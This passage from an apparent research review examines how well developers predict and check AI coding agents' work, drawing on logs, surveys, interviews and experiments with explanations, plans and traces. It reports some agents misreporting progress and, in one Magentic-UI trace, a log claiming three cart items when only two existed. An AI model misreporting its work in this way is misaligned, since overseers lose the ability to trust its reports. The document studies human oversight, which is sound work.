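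Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. *SWE-chat* counts every message that resists or redirects the agent, even when the user has simply changed her mind. Tang and colleagues count breakdowns rather than messages, so five complaints about one bug can count as one episode. They also discarded 46% of the candidate episodes extracted by a language model because the conversation didn't support them. Labelling errors add some uncertainty, because the model that labelled pushback in *SWE-chat* agreed with human experts on 79 of 100 test messages. The higher figure is therefore best read as how often users steer an agent, and the lower one as how often they object to a distinct failure.

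Neither figure gives the rate at which agents fail, because the logs have gaps. If a user abandons an agent's work, *SWE-chat* usually doesn't receive the session. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 59. Users also fix some errors without telling the agent, which hides some kinds of failure more than others. Tang and colleagues note that users tend to complain when an agent breaks an instruction, but can easily correct a small coding error in the editor.

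The logs contain even less about mistakes that users never noticed. *SWE-chat* looked for some of these by running an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people. Users in those agent-written sessions pushed back about as often as other users. Not all of the scanner's findings are serious, since a third came from a single rule about automated build settings, but they show that users who often correct an agent can still miss problems.

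Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Users kept 65% of an agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, and 56% in sessions where they shared the coding with it. The agent's work may have been better in the first kind of session, or users may have reviewed it less closely.

The biggest limitation of the logs for measuring predictions is that they don't record what users expected. A developer who gave the agent a 40% chance of success and one who gave it 95% may both write that the page is still broken. Interruptions are closer to forecasts, because the user acts before the agent finishes. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave planning mode, although that action makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Some users evidently decided from the plan alone that the agent was taking the wrong approach. But Claude Code pauses for approval at that point,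 which makes objecting easy, and nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have worked.

The logs show patterns that an attentive user could learn. In Tang and colleagues' data, if one session in a repository contained a breakdown, the next one did too 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. A recent breakdown is therefore a reason to expect another, though part of the difference may come from developers who complain more readily or hold longer sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent. Faulty code made up a smaller share of them, while cases where the agent broke instructions or misreported its progress made up a larger share. A developer whose expectations date from early 2025 might now check the code carefully but miss that the agent had ignored an instruction.

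The study leaves out every mistake that an agent fixed before anyone complained, so its figures on how problems were solved need careful reading. The conversation showed that the problem had been solved in only 9% of episodes. In those episodes, the agent had needed pushback from the developer 91% of the time and had corrected itself 3% of the time.

### Rules of thumb for accepting work

Interviews can reveal reasoning that logs don't record. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four rules of thumb for reviewing an agent's finished work. Each rule implies a prediction about when the work will be correct.

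Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One read the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between. Another had found it too slow to follow every step, so he wrote detailed specifications and a task list for the agent. This works only if agents keep to their plans, and they may not. In the same interviews, the second developer said he had seen an agent forget an important technical decision hours after making it, and a colleague described agents going off on tangents.

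Many developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. One had the agent run an agreed set of tests and report the results, which were quicker to read than the code. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code again if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. The *EviACT* audit shows how hard that is to guarantee, since some patches passed every test but were incorrect. Passing tests should still make a developer more confident that the code works, but how much more depends on what the tests cover and whether the agent wrote them.

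Skimming was also common. A developer might glance over the names and inputs of new functions to see whether any looked unnecessary, or compare the agent's summary of its changes with its stated reasons. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can expose a missing file or a pointless function, but it would probably miss a fault like the wrong error type in Valente's online shop. An agent's diagram may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

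The last rule was to trust the agent more when the code was unfamiliar. One developer said he usually had to trust an agent when it used a library he didn't know. The developer who shipped a feature in Go after a month with the language was in a similar position. Someone who can't judge a piece of code has no particular reason to think it is better than the agent's usual work, so their estimate should stay close to the base rate. These developers seem to have assumed the code was good because they saw no faults, even though they were unlikely to notice them.

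One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. This helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta's ten models failed on the same sequences far more often than chance would predict, so agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

The interviews can't show how common these rules are or how often they mislead, since nobody checked the work the developers had accepted. The developers also checked work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. So a developer who accepts work without reading it may expect faults and not mind them.

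### What developers delegate and approve

Surveys reach more people and can show whether such habits are widespread. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, automated and suspiciously fast ones. Half of the remaining respondents used agents every day.

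Respondents rated how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of development activity. On a five-point scale, 53% chose one of the top two points for testing, the highest share, and 34% did so for planning, the lowest. But the kind of activity explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. The other 70% includes measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusts to an agent.

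If developers shared an accurate picture of where agents fail and delegated accordingly, the kind of activity should matter more than it did. Ehsani and colleagues, for example, found that projects merged agents' changes clearly more often for some kinds of work than for others. However, autonomy, like delegation, is a weak measure of what developers believe about agents, because respondents had several reasons for keeping tasks. Of the respondents, 59% kept a task when the work would be faster or easier to do themselves, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. Only the last reason clearly involves predicting that the agent will have trouble.

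What respondents want from agents suggests that they learn from particular failures. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Of the people who gave that reason, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. People who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked were also more likely to want a pause when it departed from its plan. These developers seem to have a view of how agents fail, but the survey can't show whether they know when an agent will fail.

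Coding agents also ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file, and these actions can do damage that never appears in the code. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who review code carefully are therefore not clearly more careful about actions, although those who inspected the line-by-line changes approved some of the riskier actions this way less often.

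Respondents who knew about failures weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey doesn't show why people approve so readily. A developer may have correctly predicted that a command was harmless or stopped reading the requests.

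### Confidence in checking

Whether developers accept code also depends on how well they think they can check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 written accounts by researchers who program, collected in July and August 2025. Each researcher described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. They then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could have done the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could judge its output. Most used ChatGPT, and very few used an agent.

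More than half of the accounts mentioned running the code. About 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation wasn't reliably related to which checks they reported, and was almost unrelated to how many they reported (*r* = 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (*r* = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (*r* = 0.30). Those two ratings were practically unrelated, so the result doesn't simply reflect some people being more confident about everything.

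There are at least two possible explanations. People who write "I ran it" may have made other checks without mentioning them, which would hide a real connection between checking and confidence. Or people may partly rely on trust in the tool instead of checking. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which is right. They also didn't measure whether the code worked, so we don't know whether the researchers' confidence was justified. The study does show that a high rating isn't evidence that someone has checked the code.

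Researchers rated themselves more confident about evaluating charts than bug fixes. This difference is sensible, because a chart with the wrong colours is easy to spot, while a fix can remove an error message and break something else unnoticed. But a chart can also look right when the code behind it has dropped half of the data.

People with more programming experience were more confident in themselves, but no more or less confident in the tool. On average, those with less than about four years of experience rated the tool above themselves, and those with more did the reverse. Everyone described a task they had chosen to use AI for, so the accounts probably leave out tasks for which they thought it would be useless.

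*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed another 14 at work. All but one of those surveyed said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This shows that the experience is common, but it doesn't measure how often developers misjudge a patch, because one bug among a thousand good patches would be enough for a yes. Developers who reported reading code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. This is compatible with the researchers' accounts, since careful reading could catch more mistakes without making the reader more confident.

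### Where trials, logs and surveys disagree

The sources conflict on how closely developers watch agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched closely, while 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the output and intervened when needed. In the logs, users interrupted about one turn in 22. Short turns may explain part of the conflict. *SWE-chat* reports that half of all Claude Code turns last 20 seconds or less and nine in ten last under a minute and a half, so a user can sit through most of them and truthfully report watching without examining much. Habits may also have changed in the year between the interviews and the survey.

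Reliance on tests differs too. It was one of the main rules of thumb in the interviews, but only 38% of survey respondents said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code, and hardly any of the researchers mentioned them. The interviewees mostly worked at a large software company, where good test suites are common. Developers who have such suites may be the ones mainly at risk of mistaking passing tests for correctness, while others accept code after just running it.

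The sources disagree most about speed. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. The second trial, which started in August 2025, estimated time savings of 18% and 4%. When METR asked survey respondents about the value of their work rather than its speed, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

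Both the trial and the survey have known faults. The trial lost the tasks on which developers expected the largest savings. The survey had a response rate of about 2% among people contacted by email, and respondents may have counted work they would never have bothered to do without AI, such as an unimportant dashboard. They also gave noticeably different answers to two questions meant to be equivalent. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The true savings in early 2026 may lie anywhere between the two sets of figures.

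METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Many of them knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made the staff's answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. Even if it did, lowering all their estimates would make only the average more accurate and wouldn't help them predict which tasks an agent will fail.

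## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model's answers

To predict which tasks an agent will fail, a user has to know something about how it behaves, and explanations are supposed to provide that knowledge. Researchers usually test whether they do with counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees a model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a changed input. The experiments described here used short questions, personal records, text classifiers and a video game rather than coding agents. Most used another language model as the predictor instead of a person.

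### How counterfactual simulation works

A full test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers write changed versions of the question and record the model's answer to each.
3. A person sees the original question and answer, without the explanation, and predicts the model's answers to the changed questions.
4. The same person, or another, makes the predictions again with the explanation.
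5. The researchers subtract the accuracy in step 3 from the accuracy in step 4. The difference is the gain from the explanation.

Participants have to predict what the model will answer, even if they think the answer will be wrong. They have to be tested on a different question from the one explained, because an explanation often contains the answer to the original question.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco rarely eat pork and a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible but gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would behave.

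Chen and colleagues proposed two measures:

- Simulation precision = correct predictions ÷ changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer
- Simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Precision measures how often an explanation leads readers to the right prediction, and generality measures the variety of cases it applies to. Suppose a developer asks a model whether renaming a date-formatting function will break another file. The model answers yes and explains that a rename breaks every file that imports the old name. The developer then predicts the model's answers to five more questions.

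| Would this break another file? | Her prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a function that two files import | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming a class that one file imports | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming a constant that one file imports | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming a function that only a test file imports | Yes | No |
| Changing the function's default date format | Can't tell | Yes |

The last question doesn't count, because the explanation doesn't imply an answer to it. She is right about three of the other four, so precision is 0.75. If the average similarity between those four questions is 0.6, generality is 0.4. An explanation that mentioned only one file importing this function would apply to a narrower set of questions, whose average similarity might be 0.9, which would make generality 0.1.

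Without the explanation, the developer could have repeated the model's first answer every time and been right about three of the four questions. That is also a precision of 0.75, so her gain would be zero, and her score doesn't show that the explanation helped.

Chen and colleagues did not include a condition without explanations. Their human readers predicted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions with a precision of 77% to 84%. The content of the explanations mattered, since precision was 83% for normal explanations and 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. But people's ratings of an explanation's correctness and coherence barely correlated with its precision (0.01 to 0.02). Developers therefore can't assume that a convincing explanation will help them predict what the model will do next.

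### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in confidence

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation, and gave the test to both people and models. The people were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The study paired each of 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered with seven follow-up questions, written by different methods. Some follow-ups replaced a key word, some added relevant facts, and some reversed an assumption in the original question. In the first phase, participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up from its original answer alone. In the second, they also read its explanation.

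Participants' accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a gain that could be due to chance. Their average confidence that they could predict the answers rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because the explanations came in the second phase, practice may have contributed to both changes. The confidence ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether participants ended up overconfident.

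With explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's answers to 82% of the follow-up questions that added facts, but only 40% of those that reversed an assumption, which is worse than guessing. Their written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read that school lunch programmes serve eligible students and inferred that GPT-4 would not consider lunch guaranteed for most students. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading one.

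Explanations seemed to help the two model predictors far more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models, unlike the students, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 67% of questions without explanations and 95% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, even though its accuracy when it guessed fell from 89% to 86%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 77% to 84%, a gain of 8 points rather than 22. Much of the models' apparent improvement therefore came from guessing more often, which resembles the students' rise in confidence.

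### Why two studies of self-explanations disagree

A month later, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reported a clearer benefit, using only models as predictors. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Five models then predicted each of these models' answers for a second profile, which came from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs of profiles.

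Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For each of the 18 models, explanations raised average prediction accuracy, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains were 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, is a third of the possible improvement because it removes a third of the errors.

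Most of this benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The explanations mainly supplied reasons that any capable model might have had for the answer, and a little information about the particular model.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

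*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) also used models as predictors and found no consistent gain from explanations. The researchers searched models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, which involved code, Gemma 3 was explaining an animation script and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The original names apparently suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. Adding a comment that described what the parameters really did still left the error in 73% of responses.

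Five models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour, with and without self-explanations from two Qwen models. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions over reading the prompt and response alone. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on the causes their experiments had identified. The new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones less accurate.

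Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different tasks. A medical profile has few features, so an explanation that names the important ones gives an easy rule to apply to a similar patient. The cause of an odd response can be any phrase in a long prompt, and the model may not identify it. The comparison conditions also differed. Without explanations, predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study saw only an answer, while those in the later study saw a full response, which left less for an explanation to add.

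A coding agent's surprising failures resemble the random-number error more than the medical profiles. The agent works with a large amount of text, and the detail that misleads it may be one that neither the agent nor the developer would think to mention. So the null result is probably the better guide to whether an agent's explanations will help people predict these failures.

The type of explanation matters too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5 mini predict three small models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised them by about 3 to 4. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3 itself, but also by 18 points on average when it predicted the other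 two models. Much of what the predictor learned was therefore about the passage rather than the model whose reasoning it read.

### What a model predictor can show about people

A model can predict another model's answers well without using an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. It used equal numbers of cases that the classifiers got right and wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match the classifier half the time. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the category names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, because they solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes.

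Adding explanations changed few of these predictions. In one comparison, predictors did equally well whether the explanation described the classifier's dentist concept with words about teeth and dentistry or with words about scholarship and professors. When the researchers hid the category names so that predictors couldn't rely on them, the best-scoring explanation just revealed the names. The predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make more use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, testing them on more of the explained model's errors, and choosing tasks that the predictors can't easily solve.

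The same shortcut could affect research on coding agents. A model asked whether an agent will complete a task can try to solve it, and may predict well because the same things are hard for both. Its forecast would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about the agent from an explanation.

Evidence is mixed on whether models make similar predictions to people. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other on the general-knowledge questions. In the January study, the models' yes-or-no predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. Chen and colleagues asked what followed logically from an explanation, whereas the students in the January study had to guess when the explanation left the answer open.

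Tests with model predictors can show whether an explanation contains information that some reader could use, but not whether a developer would notice it or how confident she would become. A null result from a strong predictor doesn't rule out a benefit for people, because a strong model may already have the information that a person would learn from the explanation. In Karvonen and colleagues' work, the same explanations helped weaker predictors and misled stronger ones, and nobody has tested which group developers resemble.

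### A game with agents built to fail

People did seem to learn from explanations in an experiment where the AI's failures followed hidden rules. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the study, part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Participants with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II played a small custom version in which they defended a base against waves of enemies. They could control all their soldiers, called Marines, themselves or hand some to an AI agent.

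The researchers had built the agents to fail under particular conditions. One failed if an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. It then stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy. Failures occurred in about a third of the waves, so it helped to know when to use the agent.

Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its actions. They replayed earlier games, saw which conditions had influenced each action, read the explanations aloud and discussed what they meant. Their mental models and their scores with the agent improved after the explanations, but neither improved significantly without explanations. Participants became better at choosing when to use the agent. Some also prevented failures, for example by drawing enemies out of the bottom-left quarter.

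Some participants held on to false beliefs about the agent despite the explanations. Several dismissed it as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Some described the agent as frightened or overwhelmed when it was following a simple rule, such as attacking the nearest enemy. This fits Druce and colleagues' conclusion that people quickly form strong beliefs about an AI and give them up only after consistent, compelling explanations.

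*Brittle AI* reports no sample size or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. Participants also had an experimenter, a tutorial and a lot of guided practice, which is much more help than a developer gets from reading a two-sentence explanation from an agent.

### Planting failures in a coding agent

When researchers plant a failure, they choose the rule for when the agent fails, so they know for certain what a correct mental model would contain. They rarely know this with an ordinary agent. Participants can't have learned the rule from earlier experience, and researchers can make it unrelated to how hard a task looks, so general knowledge of programming won't reveal it. Researchers also decide how often failures occur and can make them nearly certain when the rule's condition holds, so the scores depend much less on luck.

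A researcher could do this with a coding agent by altering one of its tools. Suppose the search tool silently returns only the first 20 matches. The agent will then rename a function correctly if the code mentions it 15 times, but miss some mentions if there are 30. The researcher would have to block other ways of searching and run each task several times, in case the agent notices failing tests and recovers.

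The tasks should separate the true rule from plausible alternatives. A developer might conclude that the agent fails in large projects, so the tasks should include large projects where the function appears ten times and small ones where it appears 30 times. All participants would first predict the outcomes of some tasks, then spend equal time watching the agent work on others. One group would see only the runs, another would also get a correct explanation, and a third would see the runs with a fluent but false explanation. Everyone would then predict the outcomes of new tasks and describe when the agent fails. If the false explanation raised confidence as much as the correct one, confidence would not be evidence of understanding.

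If the agent succeeded 95% of the time when the function had few mentions and 5% of the time when it had many, and both cases were equally common, someone who knew the rule could expect an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of about 0.05. Always predicting the base rate would give an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. A final round could let participants change the request, as the StarCraft players changed the battlefield. Someone who understood the failure might ask the agent to rename the function one folder at a time.

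Success in such a study would show that people can learn a rule about an agent's failures from an explanation, but not that they can predict ordinary failures, which have less tidy causes and depend partly on chance. Participants who suspect a planted fault may also look for patterns more carefully than they would at work. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with tools that read a model's internal activity. These tools had helped researchers uncover behaviour deliberately trained into models but did not help predict behaviour that arose naturally.

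Researchers could reduce this problem by using natural failures whose causes they have established. The random-number error is one example, since changing two names nearly eliminates it. A study could show developers the original script and Gemma's wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and ask them how likely the model is to repeat the mistake after the names change.

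## Experiments on plans, traces and final reports

A developer who doesn't read and test all of a coding agent's code judges a finished run partly by the agent's plan, trace and final report. Several experiments have tested whether cues like these help people tell good work from bad. Most were small, and only some involved code.

### Judging a plan

Developers often treat an agent's plan as a guide to what it did. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans, using 248 crowd workers and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than current ones. For each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, the assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant while it worked, some could do both, and the rest could only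 watch.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a plan rated as high quality or distrusted a plan with any flaw. Three of the six original plans had flaws. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the good ones and about 87% of the flawed ones, so on average their trust didn't depend on whether a plan had flaws.

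Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate; about half of the answers were right in every group. Editing slightly improved the currency exchange plan but lowered the average quality of all three plans that were good to begin with.

Even a perfect judge of plans would have struggled to predict the results. The table covers the 63 people who could only watch.

| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
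|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Users can spot some mistakes by reading a plan, but not the ones an agent will make while following it. The plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. The plan for the trip was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan for the credit card bill was flawed but usually worked.

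Participants who could correct the assistant while it worked got the right result for the trip about 23% of the time, so people can catch some mistakes along the way. But they were no better at judging whether the finished tasks were correct. About 65% of those judgements were right whether or not participants could make corrections.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explanations seemed to help people tell correct plans from incorrect ones. Thirty people judged plans that GPT-4o had written for a robot that had to move balls between rooms. Half of the plans were correct. Participants judged 76% of the plans correctly without an explanation and 88% with one (*p* = 0.02).

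However, each explanation told participants whether the plan was correct, as in "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps of moving ball4". Participants decided after reading it, whereas in the comparison condition they decided before learning the answer. The researchers also prepared the explanations by hand. Anyone who believed them could have got every answer right, so the experiment shows that people mostly accept a correct verdict when they are given one. It does not show that an agent's reasons help people reach a correct verdict themselves.

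The same participants also revised plans by choosing one of two steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Accuracy was 69%, slightly lower than for unrevised plans, while trust in the planner was higher, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.85. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan is a corrected one, but both differences could be due to chance. The comparison of trust also wasn't fair, because participants had just learned whether the unrevised plan worked, and half of the time it didn't, whereas they saw only the revised plan, not whether it worked.

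### Three studies of an agent's trace

A trace contains much more information than a plan, including the agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can find those mistakes. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and can run code. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

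In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its work in the ordinary interface, which shows the plan, every action, summaries, screenshots and a final answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

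Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer or opened the trace only if the answer looked odd. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it can't catch a wrong answer that looks plausible, like the aquarium savings.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants read a summary of a finished run and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also consult the full trace.

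Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgements), 52% with the linked text (12 of 23) and 65% with the checklist (15 of 23). The study was too small for these differences to mean much. Each kind of summary also had its own tasks, so the mistakes in the checklist tasks may have been easier to find. Participants spent longer with the checklist, averaging nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with seven with the flowchart.

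The participants' written comments are more informative than the scores. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it leaves out the details of each step, where many of the errors were. The list of assumptions was popular, and two participants used it to find errors.

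The third study tested a new interface that combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from a version of the agent built on GPT-5, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could also use a web browser to check anything.

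The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
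| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as without it. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. With so few people, the study can't rule out a real benefit or harm. The estimated effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94.

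The rise in confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer was larger, at 0.85 standard deviations, but the interval (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero. The interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats 22 judgements by 12 people as independent.

If the rise is real, it matters more than an ordinary increase in confidence would. With the ordinary trace, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they rightly accepted an answer than when they wrongly accepted one, so a participant with time to recheck a few answers could have started with those she felt least sure about. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, so she could no longer have used her confidence to choose which answers to recheck.

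This may be partly because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met a requirement, they gave it a green tick, so the checklist repeated some of the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Correct arithmetic may have reassured them about the whole answer.

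The new interface may have saved some time. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with it, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace, though this difference could also be due to chance. Because participants had a browser, many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

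### Comments that describe code

Agents also explain their work inside the code, through comments and tests. A developer who doesn't want to read a whole function might read only its assertions, which are lines that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. Researchers have proposed this as a faster way to review AI-written code, but it works only if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

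In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They had to decide whether each assertion was right, assuming the function itself was correct.

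Participants recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect. As yes-or-no predictions, these answers have an AUC of about 0.61. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not the participant judged it correctly, so a programmer's confidence did not help identify which judgements to trust.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned [1]. The incorrect assertion expected [1, 1] because it didn't handle an element that appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Running the assertion on a list with a repeated element would have exposed the mistake, but a reader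 has to think of that case first.

Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they recognised as incorrect, and 97 seconds on those they accepted. For correct assertions, right and wrong judgements took about the same time. Quick acceptance is therefore a slight warning sign, although the experiment can't show whether people who accept quickly would do better if they slowed down.

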